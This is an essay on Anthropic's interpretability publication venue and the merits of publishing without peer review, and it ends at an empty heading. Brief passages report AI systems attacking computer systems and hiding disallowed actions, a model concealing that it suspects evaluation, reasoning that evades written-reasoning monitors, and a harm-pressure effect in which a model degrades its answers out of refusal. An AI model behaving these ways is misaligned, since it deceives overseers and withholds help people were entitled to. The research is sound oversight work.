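# The Transformer Circuits Thread: publishing interpretability research outside peer review

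## What the Transformer Circuits Thread is and how it grew out of Distill

The Transformer Circuits Thread (the Thread) is the website where the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, publishes its research. Since December 2021, the team has used it to publish long articles with interactive figures, as well as short informal posts, instead of submitting its work to a journal or conference. Researchers elsewhere cite the longer articles much as they cite published papers, and some terms now standard in the field, such as "induction head", first appeared on the Thread.

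Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of neural networks to learn how they compute their outputs. A language model is a neural network with billions of numerical parameters. Training sets these numbers automatically, and no engineer writes the rules the model follows. One way to investigate why a model gave a certain answer is to compare its inputs with its outputs. Interpretability researchers instead examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the Thread's first full article, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) likened this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. A transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models, and a circuit is a group of parts inside a network that together carry out an identifiable step. Anthropic says the purpose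 of this research is safety, because staff who can see what a model is computing may catch cases where its stated reasoning differs from what it is doing.

### Peer review

In peer review, a journal or conference chooses independent experts to assess a paper and uses their assessments to decide whether to accept it. At a journal, an editor reads the submission first and may reject it immediately. Otherwise, the editor sends it to a few specialists, who write reports. The authors then revise the paper, and the editor accepts or rejects it.

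Most machine-learning research goes through conferences, which run the same process on a fixed schedule. Authors submit a paper of eight to ten pages, usually without their names, by a deadline. Several reviewers score it, and the authors have a short time to reply. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, then weighs the scores and recommends a decision to the programme chairs. Reviewers advise, but only the editor or the chairs can reject a paper, and they step aside when the paper is their own. The largest conferences reject most submissions, though authors can still post rejected papers online.

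### Distill, 2017 to 2021

Distill was a peer-reviewed web journal for machine learning. It opened in March 2017 with backing from Google, OpenAI and others. Its founding editors were Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who both later joined Anthropic's interpretability team. Its articles were web pages, many with interactive diagrams. In an article on momentum, an optimisation method, readers drag sliders and watch the algorithm overshoot its target or settle. Distill set no word limits and told prospective authors that writing and illustrating an article often took more than 100 hours.

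Distill reviewed articles on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An author put the article in a GitHub repository, which could be private at first, and emailed the editors. An editor spent roughly one to four weeks deciding whether the article looked like a fit. If it did, the editor brought in outside reviewers for another one to three months. They judged whether the article advanced the research community's discussion, whether it communicated outstandingly well, and whether it had scientific integrity, which included whether the high-level claims matched the results and whether the authors were open about weaknesses. When Distill published an article, it made the whole repository public, including the reviews. Reviews of rejected work stayed private unless the author chose to share them. The editors warned that they would have to reject many articles, including good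 ones that other venues might take.

Readers could keep raising problems with a Distill article as GitHub issues after publication, and if an author left a significant one unanswered, Distill's moderators could display it in the article's margin. When an editor submitted an article, the other editors had to appoint a researcher at arm's length from the authors as acting editor. This rule mattered in practice because the editors wrote for the journal themselves. Distill also presented itself to prospective authors as neutral, unlike a personal website, where outside contributors may get less credit.

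The Thread takes its name from Distill's Circuits thread, a series of articles that analysed an image-recognition network neuron by neuron. Olah and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, ran the series between March 2020 and April 2021. In the introduction, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, they explained that the usual paper did not suit the work because its natural unit was a short piece on a single circuit or a small family of features, an unusually small topic for a machine-learning paper. Distill therefore invited a running thread of such pieces, interspersed with critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields, and anyone could follow the organising in an open chat channel. The organisers asked readers to treat the articles as early-stage exploratory research. In July 2021 Distill's volunteer editors, citing burnout among other reasons, put the journal on indefinite hiatus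 and stopped taking submissions.

### The founding statement

Anthropic's team had begun work on transformers that same year, and by December it had an article but no obvious place to publish it. On the home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team explained that interpretability research "benefits a lot from interactive articles" and that "previously we would have submitted to Distill". With Distill closed, the team was following "David Ha's approach of simply creating websites" for research projects. Ha, then a researcher at Google, had created a website for *World Models*, a 2018 project on agents that learn inside their own simulation of a game. Readers could play with the simulation in the browser.

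The team would have preferred to publish in a peer-reviewed journal, and it regretted losing the format. The statement did not argue against peer review or discuss conferences, which were still open to the team but take static documents of limited length. Ha's example is only a partial precedent, because Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber also put a version of *World Models* through review at the NeurIPS conference in the same year. Anthropic's team adopted the website but generally did not publish conference versions of its articles.

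The team kept Distill's interactive web page, the idea of a running thread and, in some articles, comments by outside experts, but not the editor with power to reject articles, the public record of reviews or the acting editor for conflicts of interest. The statement raised the possibility of collaborations with other institutions on the site. By July 2026 the site's feed, as relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, had the description "Anthropic's Interpretability Research" under its title.

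### What the team publishes

Anthropic's index of the site distinguishes several kinds of post, and the team attaches a different degree of confidence to each.

| Kind of post | Examples | How the team presents it |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022), *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) | As research findings, at full length |
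| Note or essay | *Distributed Representations* (May 2023), *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), *Sparse Crosscoders* (October 2024) | As "informal", "opinionated" or "preliminary" |
| Tools, exercises and talks | *Garcon*, *PySvelte*, *Exercises*, *Videos* (all December 2021) | As aids to other researchers; the talks as "very rough" |
| Circuits Update | First in May 2023, most recently in October 2026 | As remarks at a lab meeting |

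In the first full article, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers (GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96). Of the two usual kinds of component, these models had only attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. The team rewrote the network's equations as a sum of separate paths from input to output, so that they could study each path's contribution on its own. A model with no attention layers can predict the next word only from the current one. With one layer, a head can also look back at a single earlier word and adjust the prediction. With two layers, heads can work together, and the team found what they named induction heads. A head in the first layer marks each word with the word that came before it. A head in the second layer then looks for an earlier word marked with the current word, and copies that earlier word as the prediction.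 If "Ada Lovelace" occurred earlier and the text has reached "Ada" again, the model predicts "Lovelace".

The article is many times as long as a conference paper, and readers can point at a word in its figures to see which earlier words a head attends to. Symbols beside the 25 names mark the core research contributors and those who built the infrastructure, and a statement near the end describes who did what. The authors called their steps "very preliminary" and devoted a section to whether they fully understood even the one-layer models. A section for comments follows the main text, and then further intuitions, notation and technical details, most of which a conference paper would have put in a supplement.

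The Thread also includes collections of preliminary results called Circuits Updates. Each opens with a request that readers treat the results like those a colleague might share in a few minutes at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for January adds that some items are minor points the team will probably never write a paper about. Between May 2023 and April 2025 the team posted twelve of these collections and four full-length articles, so for much of the Thread's life a regular visitor would mostly have seen work the team did not consider finished.

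The October 2026 update is typical in scale. In July, the team had published a full article introducing the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a method for reading which words a model's internal state disposes it to say. It measures how small changes in that state would change the output and averages the measurements over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported that some positions contribute mostly noise. Their version, the J++ lens, sorts the internal states into clusters, computes an average for each cluster and learns how much weight each should get, which in practice discards the bad clusters. In their own tests, it more reliably showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The report is three short paragraphs long. The experiments are in a post on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, and in code that anyone can run.

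### How far the work is outside peer review

The Thread is outside peer review in the sense that no editor or programme chair outside Anthropic decides whether an article appears there. This still allows for several practices that resemble peer review or complement it.

Some articles also appear on arXiv, the preprint server that most machine-learning researchers use. The team posted *Toy Models of Superposition* there in 2022, and *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of how Claude represents emotions, in April 2026. Posting there makes an article easier to find and cite, but arXiv's moderators check only that a submission is on topic and has the form of a scholarly paper, not whether its findings hold.

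Members of the team do publish in peer-reviewed venues. Several of them co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey with many authors that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted in September 2025. But Anthropic's index, which covers everything up to April 2025, lists no journal or conference for any of the Thread's own articles. The latest articles don't name one either. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic as the affiliation, a date and an address for correspondence, but no venue.

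Someone besides the authors often reads the work before it goes up. Some full articles include invited commentary, which consists of signed assessments by outside experts whom the authors chose. One post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June lists three authors and an editor, Nick Turner, who is a member of the team. Such an editor can improve a text considerably, but Turner answers to the same employer as the authors, which is the situation Distill's acting-editor rule was meant to prevent.

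### The Thread in December 2026

Olah remains the team's most prominent figure. Fortune (2026) described the Anthropic co-founder as the company's interpretability research lead in a June report on his appearance beside Pope Leo XIV at the presentation of an encyclical on AI. In January 2024, Olah, Carter and three colleagues signed the team's statement of priorities. The newest such statement, dated December 3, 2026, is by Jack Lindsey, who leads a group at Anthropic called Model Psych, according to his profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The group studies topics such as models' introspection and awareness of being tested, and uses its methods to audit the models Anthropic sells.

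The team's main aim had long been to understand a network completely, by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that over the past year the emphasis had moved to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing a model's thinking at a higher level. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming a weaker safeguard, and methods that inspect activations directly might compensate. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than a predecessor's.

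Lindsey also pointed to cases of Claude and other systems attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Another concern is that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well, "often generalizes poorly" beyond the situations it covers.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar turn a year earlier. Neel Nanda, who was second author of the Thread's first article, now works there. He and colleagues including Lewis Smith announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 LessWrong post. They described moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems they could help solve directly. The post, too, was published without peer review, on a forum where any member can reply.

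The new priorities change what depends on a Thread article being right. Elhage and colleagues wrote about miniature networks that any laboratory could train. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe the model's activations in plain English and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. Anthropic used this method as part of its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and in some tests it indicated that Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers released code and trained versions for open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, but Claude's own parameters are not public. Some of the team's safety work now appears outside the Thread. The investigations of security incidents that Lindsey cites are on Anthropic's main website, and the finding about Mythos 5.2 is in its system card, the report that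 a developer issues alongside a new model.

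## The case for publishing this way

When the team launched the Thread, it said it was using its own website because it wanted interactive articles and Distill had closed. Five months earlier, Distill's editors had made the much broader argument that most papers would be better served by being self-published. They made it in *Distill Hiatus*, the essay announcing the closure (Distill, 2021), which Olah drafted with Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam.

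### Why Distill's editors gave up on the journal

Distill's founders hoped that more researchers would write explanations and build interactive figures if they got academic credit for them. At the launch, Nielsen (2017), a member of the steering committee, wrote in *Distill* that its articles would appear in Google Scholar, which would help authors get that credit. After four years, the editors no longer believed this would work. In their experience, more liberal institutions took a good unusual article seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones ignored it even in a journal. They also decided that the lack of a venue was a smaller obstacle than the great effort these articles take and the rarity of people who are good at both science and design.

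The editors were also in an awkward position. Most of their work was mentoring that readers never saw. They redesigned diagrams, improved the writing and helped authors decide what to explain. An editor could spend weeks championing an article and then have to reject it. Some contributed so much that authors offered them co-authorship, which would have been fair credit but would have meant they could no longer judge the article independently. Critics already complained that Distill published too many articles by its editors, and the editors held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value.

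The researchers behind the thread expected informal review to work better than formal review. In formal review, authors have the most at stake but almost no control over the process, while reviewers have too many papers and no reason to hurry. An author who asks colleagues for comments will organise the process quickly, and the colleagues can concentrate on helping someone they know because they are not deciding whether the paper gets published.

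The essay also acknowledges that peer review can guard against misinformation and irreproducible results, and that it saves readers time by filtering papers. It gives junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere and pushes rival groups to answer each other's criticism. Hiding authors' names from reviewers may also make decisions fairer. The editors doubted that journals were the most effective way to get these benefits, and suggested concentrating review on important or controversial papers. When Distill organised public discussions of such papers, reviewers put in far more effort than they did for routine reviews.

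These arguments rest on the editors' experience, and they often wrote "we suspect". They also fit the Thread imperfectly. The editors thought standalone websites could be neutral ground for authors from different institutions, but the Thread belongs to one company. They also argued that most papers need little protection against error because only a few specialists read them. That argument applies less well to articles on methods that Anthropic uses to audit its models before release. On the editors' own reasoning, those are the articles that deserve concentrated outside review.

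### Research debt

The belief that explanation deserves this much effort goes back to *Research Debt*, an essay from Distill's first week. In it, Olah and Carter (2017) compared a field's badly explained and half-digested ideas to the debt programmers build up by writing quick, messy code. Because of this debt, newcomers must spend time working out what earlier authors meant.

Olah and Carter described a trade-off between the effort of explaining an idea and the effort of understanding it. In a group of N researchers who all need to follow one another's work, each person explains once and reads everybody else, so each person's total effort is roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining one's own work and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's. Extra work on explanations raises a but lowers b, and the saving grows with the size of the group. When b stays high, researchers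 cope by specialising, and the field fragments. Olah and Carter also gave the example of Olah's blog posts, which averaged over 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second would save about 30 hours.

They also considered this work, which they named distillation, part of research. A good explanation often needs a new abstraction, notation or picture, and finding one can be as hard as making the original discovery. Much of the contribution of the Thread's first article, for example, was its new way of writing out a transformer's equations. Olah and Carter did not measure research debt, and their formula is only a way of thinking about the problem. Their argument justifies spending longer on an article, but it has no bearing on whether an outside editor should be able to reject one.

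### Whether interactive articles help readers

The evidence that interactive articles help readers is mostly indirect. *Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than sixty such articles and on research in education, journalism and visualisation. Experiments support several techniques these articles use. People learn better from words and pictures together than from either alone. They also learn better when the material comes in segments and when they explain passages to themselves. Hohman told Storybench, a site about digital journalism, that the overall benefit was a "moderate boost in information retention".

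But those experiments tested individual components of interactive articles. Hohman and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had done little to evaluate the articles themselves, and that laboratory results might not hold for ordinary reading. In one of the few reports from real use, *The New York Times* said that only a fraction of its readers used the interactive parts, and suggested that designers include fewer of them. Conlen's doctoral thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, also noted a lack of evidence about how people use the format. The format may suit the Thread's readers better, because researchers have more reason than newspaper readers to explore a figure, but this is a guess.

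Even if interactive figures do not improve learning, they let readers inspect examples that the authors did not pick out. In the April 2025 Circuits Update, Chen and Lindsey (2025) traced how Claude refused a disguised request for bomb-making instructions, and argued that no component specific to making bombs seemed to drive the refusal. Readers who checked every component in the post's diagrams might have noticed a few that appeared to be about making bombs. Chen and Lindsey explained that the published displays were misleading because the public dataset behind them was too narrow. Readers of a static paper with a few chosen examples would have been much less likely to spot the problem.

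### Publishing small results

Olah and Carter observed that some researchers understand an idea much better than published work suggests, often because no journal would publish what they know. Such material, including small results, can appear in the Circuits Updates.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) put together 129 two-choice questions and gave them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Claude model. It answered all of them correctly. They then added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The model still picked answers, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. The researchers called this effect harm pressure.

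They first checked whether the model still distinguished the right answer from the wrong one. A second, smaller network had split the model's internal activity into more readable components called features, one of which normally becomes active over correct answers. Under harm pressure this feature was weaker, but in 93% of cases it was still more active over the correct answer than over the wrong one, so the model apparently still distinguished them.

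The researchers next examined the attention heads that normally find the correct answer and carry its letter forward. The heads' attention was now muddled between the two options, so the wrong letter did not have to come from a later part of the network. An attention head compares a "query" at its current position with a "key" at each earlier position, and attends more to the positions that match well. Goel and colleagues found that a refusal feature on the query side interacted negatively with features on the key side that detect harm. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features, and it reduced the heads' attention to the correct answer.

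In ordinary conversations, the same refusal feature activates when the model detects a harmful request and offers something else. When the researchers suppressed the feature, accuracy rose to 93%. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because changing the suspected cause also changed the behaviour.

Several things remained unexplained. Suppressing the harm-detection feature over the correct answer did not reliably restore accuracy, although strengthening it over the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Some of the relevant activity lay outside the features the researchers had identified. The base model, the version before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, scored 100% on the dataset and showed no harm pressure. The researchers did not know whether later training had created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

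A major conference would probably have rejected this work as it stood. The experiment covers one model and 129 questions that the researchers assembled themselves, and it leaves obvious loose ends. Reviewers would have asked, reasonably, for more models and a larger dataset. Several more months of work might have made it a good conference paper, and a workshop, where standards for preliminary work are looser, might have accepted it sooner. The Thread let the team publish without deciding whether the extra work was worthwhile. Other researchers got a specific idea to test, though they could not repeat the experiment on Claude's parameters. Goel and colleagues had already seen similar patterns when users described medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice.

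Short posts also suit failures, which journals tend to neglect. Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, for 13 years, wrote in *Peer Review* (2006) that reviewing had been strongly biased against studies in which a treatment did not work. Chen and Lindsey's post partly reported a failure. They found that spelling out "bomb" letter by letter made Claude more likely to refuse, even when the user only wanted to know how to detect a bomb. Their tracing method led them to this discovery but could not explain it, and they said so. Elsewhere in the same update, Chen and Joshua Batson described features active across much of the text a model reads. Neel Nanda then told them about two related papers, and on May 2 they added a comparison with both. A conference reviewer might have caught the same omission, but it would have taken months.

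### Pictures and cases as evidence

Much of what the Thread publishes consists of diagrams and single cases, which reviewers trained in more established fields may regard as anecdotes. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Olah and Jermyn argued that such evidence can be strong. They pointed to Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted. Any single number leaves out most of the data it summarizes. This matters less in a mature field, where researchers know what their standard measures mean and have only a few hypotheses to choose between. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is the right basic concept.

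They were especially critical of papers that define a metric, claim that it represents some interesting property, and then carefully measure the metric. Error bars show how precisely the researchers measured the metric, but not whether it tracks the property. Anthropic's team had made this mistake itself. Numerical scores for one training technique looked promising, and the researchers didn't realize the scores were misleading until they examined the resulting features.

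Olah and Jermyn proposed the "signal of structure" as an alternative test. They argued that a qualitative observation is trustworthy when it has a pattern too detailed to have come from chance or the measuring instrument. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. Even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull samples first, the cells would still have been real, so choosing the best case does not invalidate the evidence. Olah and Jermyn also cautioned that saliency maps, pictures meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on, can look richly structured when the structure often comes from the original image.

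I think the argument works best for showing that something exists. Hooke's drawings proved that there was something to explain, but they didn't show what cells do.

The disputed claims on the Thread are usually about what a feature means or does, and testing them also requires experiments like the suppression test in the harm-pressure study. Olah and Jermyn themselves warned that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work, which is a reason to want sceptical readers before publication as well as after.

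### How many errors reviewers catch

The case for doing without peer review is stronger if reviewers miss most errors. Medical researchers have tested this by planting errors in manuscripts. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers or requiring reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

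A larger trial gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three test papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training during the trial, but it made only a slight difference.

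These averages probably make reviewing look worse than it is. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford and one of the reviewers in the eight-error experiment, wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had stopped after listing three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, so a reviewer who lists few errors may still have done the job. Journals also use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each found a random 29% of the major errors (the average for Schroter's first paper), together they would find about 64%. The real figure would be lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors.

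Still, Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection had spotted fewer errors than those who did. Both studies concerned medical manuscripts, so the percentages may not carry over to interpretability, where a reviewer might need to rerun code to find a mistake. The studies give good reason to doubt that a reviewed paper is free of serious errors, but they do not show that review is useless, because catching even two errors before publication saves readers from having to find them.

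### How consistent conference decisions are

Machine-learning researchers have also measured whether two committees would make the same decision about the same paper. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, tested this in 2014 and 2021, each time sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported on the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

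| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | 50.6% |

About half of the accepted papers would therefore have changed if the conference had run its process again. The committees agreed much more often about what to reject. In 2021 they rejected the same 462 papers and accepted the same 99. Cortes and Lawrence also estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, came from personal opinion. They found that higher scores in 2014 correlated with more citations seven years later for rejected papers, but not for accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying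 good ones.

Neither experiment measured how many errors reviewers caught. Two committees can disagree about whether a correct result is interesting, or agree and both be wrong. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the disputed papers, 48% of responses described a borderline case with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method. Those cases are evidence that review is unreliable, but also that it catches some serious problems.

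More recent figures suggest that reviewing has stayed about this inconsistent while the field has grown. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from ICLR, another major conference, to simulate what a second committee would have decided each year from 2017 to 2025. Estimated disagreement was between 20% and 25%, with no robust trend, although submissions rose from 489 to 11,663. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it estimated 21.9% disagreement, but the real committees had disagreed on 26.6%, so the true figure for ICLR may be somewhat higher. By 2025 authors were withdrawing about a quarter of ICLR papers before a decision. Reviewers had also begun to use AI. Huang cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues that language models had substantially modified about 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR's 2024 reviews.

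Acceptance at a conference would give readers of the Thread only modest extra evidence that an article was right. The reviewers' comments might be more useful, but authors can get comments like these without submitting to a conference if they ask people willing to be blunt.

### What it costs

Researchers who accept the whole argument may still be unable to publish this way. Distill's volunteer editors often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article, on top of the author's own work. They said this was comparable to writing a short article themselves, and they could not keep it up. Hohman and colleagues compared making an interactive article to building a website, and said it requires a combination of writing, design and programming skills that few researchers have. They added that researchers whose careers depend on how many papers they publish have little reason to spend the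 time.

Anthropic can pay people to make interactive articles, but a doctoral student or a small university group would usually have to give up another paper to make one. The short updates are much easier to imitate, since they need little more than a web page and a willingness to publish unfinished work.

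## The case against unreviewed publication by a company

### Commercial interest

Anthropic sells the models that its interpretability team studies, so it has a commercial interest in what readers conclude from the team's articles. The company filed to go public in 2026. A finding that Claude has something like a mind may attract customers and recruits, and a finding that researchers can read its reasoning may reassure regulators. Even if the team falsifies nothing, commercial pressure can affect which topics it pursues, how it words its titles and which results the company promotes.

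Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who works on theories of consciousness, criticized the Thread's article on the J-lens in July 2026 in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*. The article had borrowed the term "global workspace" from consciousness research. Hoel wrote that it, like an earlier article on introspection, "seems unlikely to ever be peer-reviewed", and that "the difference between press releases and research is getting thinner and thinner". Anthropic had promoted the article with a large social media campaign, and it was too long for even a specialist to answer in full promptly. Hoel accepted that people at AI companies may sincerely believe what they say about consciousness, but he argued that hinting at consciousness also helps a company recruit and encourages customers to become attached to the product.

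The team publishes the same findings in several forms. Team member Emmanuel Ameisen said in *The Utility of Interpretability*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, that the March 2025 release consisted of a methods paper, a findings paper, a blog post and a short video for a very wide audience. People who only watch the video are unlikely to read the section on limitations.

Peer review would not remove the commercial interest, though. Companies publish in journals too, and reviewers never see the studies a company decides not to submit. The team also publishes unflattering findings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found Claude working backwards from a target answer and making up an intermediate result to fit. They also warned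 that failing to find a problem in a model with their methods would be only weak evidence that the model was safe. Hoel has a stake as well, since his post promotes his own new organisation, Bicameral Labs, which works on theories of consciousness.

The acknowledgements partly show how Anthropic vets articles before release. Three colleagues suggested important control experiments for the introspection article, and Olah gave detailed comments on parts of the text. For *Biology*, the team thanked 35 people who had read an early version, including Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a competitor, and academics such as Yonatan Belinkov and Yoshua Bengio. This is substantial scientific criticism, but the authors decide what to do with it. The acknowledgements also don't show whether managers, lawyers or publicists can delay, reword or stop an article, which a reader worried about commercial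 pressure would most want to know.

### Experiments that outsiders cannot repeat

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot examine Claude's internals to check the team's findings. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the team trained sparse autoencoders, networks that extract features, on Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic published an interactive browser of the features and briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version with its Golden Gate Bridge feature fixed on. But it kept both Claude's parameters and the trained autoencoders private.

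Anthropic released more with *Biology*, but the same limit applied. The team built a "replacement model" with 30 million features that approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used it to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influence which others as the model answers a given prompt. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

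Readers can explore an interactive graph for each case study, and a companion article, *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method. However, readers cannot produce a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku for their own prompts or repeat the Texas experiment. This matters because Lindsey and colleagues, as they clearly state, chose to present their successes, and outsiders cannot examine the prompts on which the method gave little insight.

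Anthropic has responded by releasing tools for other models. Later in the spring of 2025 it worked with Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, to publish open-source software that draws attribution graphs for open-weight models. Ameisen pointed out that such research needs little computing power and some of these models run on a laptop. Anthropic also released code for the J-lens, and someone at another AI company soon ran it on a range of open models. Hoel, who also had technical objections to the J-lens article, credited Anthropic for releasing the code but complained that it had not released enough detail for a full replication.

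With these tools, outsiders can test whether a method works and whether other models have similar mechanisms. They cannot settle a claim about Claude, because an effect missing from a smaller model may still exist in Claude. The objection is strong, but it is mainly to secrecy, and peer review would not solve the problem. Conferences accept papers on closed models, and their reviewers do not normally get access to the parameters.

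### Missing controls and the introspection article

Reviewers can insist on another experiment before a journal or conference accepts a paper. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Lindsey published on the Thread in October 2025, is a good case for judging how much this matters, because several outside groups have since rerun its main experiment with extra controls.

Lindsey tested whether Claude can report on its internal state or only talks plausibly about it. He recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for 100 other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented bread. He then told Claude that he would inject a "thought" into its mind on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added the pattern to the activations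 while Claude read the question and replied. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported the thought without having already mentioned the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. To check whether the injections simply made Claude more likely to answer yes, Lindsey repeated them with 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in wrong yes answers.

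He was open about the limits. He called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent", and noted that he had used few prompts and that injection is an artificial situation. He acknowledged that he had not directly shown that the model has an internal representation of its own state, which his definition of introspective awareness required. He suggested the model might just have a mechanism for detecting anomalies. But the title was much bolder, and according to Hoel the work was a blockbuster on social media.

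#### What the follow-up studies found

Some of the follow-ups supported Lindsey. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Ameisen and Lindsey co-wrote, found the effect in open-weight models. Several rewordings of the prompt gave moderate detection rates and no false positives, though two others gave more false positives and fewer detections. In Gemma 3 27B, the paper traced detection to two groups of features. One group responds to the injection and suppresses the other, which otherwise makes the model answer no. Removing the model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from zero to 7.3%.

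*Latent Introspection* (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whose written answers denied any injection, though its internal predictions showed signs that it had detected one. Giving the model accurate information about introspection raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false positives. Similar information made detection less accurate in a larger Llama model, so results from a single prompt can mislead in either direction.

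Other studies pointed to simpler explanations. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, which at first appeared to detect injections with up to 97.3% accuracy. But the injections pushed the model towards yes by almost exactly the same amount when it was asked factual questions whose answer was no, so its apparent detection was just a bias towards yes. That bias can't explain why the model could also identify which of ten sentences had received the injection up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance.

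Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest open models with 821 injected concepts. The models often detected an injection but were much worse at naming the concept. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". As controls, Lederman and Mahowald also asked whether a *different* model had received an injection, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. When they injected at some layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself. At the layers they considered most reliable, Qwen still said yes to the cow question in up to 16.3% of coherent answers, but it reported injections into itself more often than it said yes to any control question. They concluded that the models do detect that something unusual has happened, but mostly guess what it was.

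In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested what the models were detecting by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when they could give a separate answer for manipulation by prompt, they could not reliably tell it apart from injection. This suggests that they were responding to anything odd, not specifically to changes in their activations. It does not rule out introspection. As Singh and colleagues noted, a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them.

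*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reported the most negative result. None of the eight open models it tested could distinguish a real intervention from a sham better than chance. But in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the intervention, a simple classifier reading the same activations distinguished them with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. The largest of these models had 15 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about Claude.

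#### What a reviewer would have asked for

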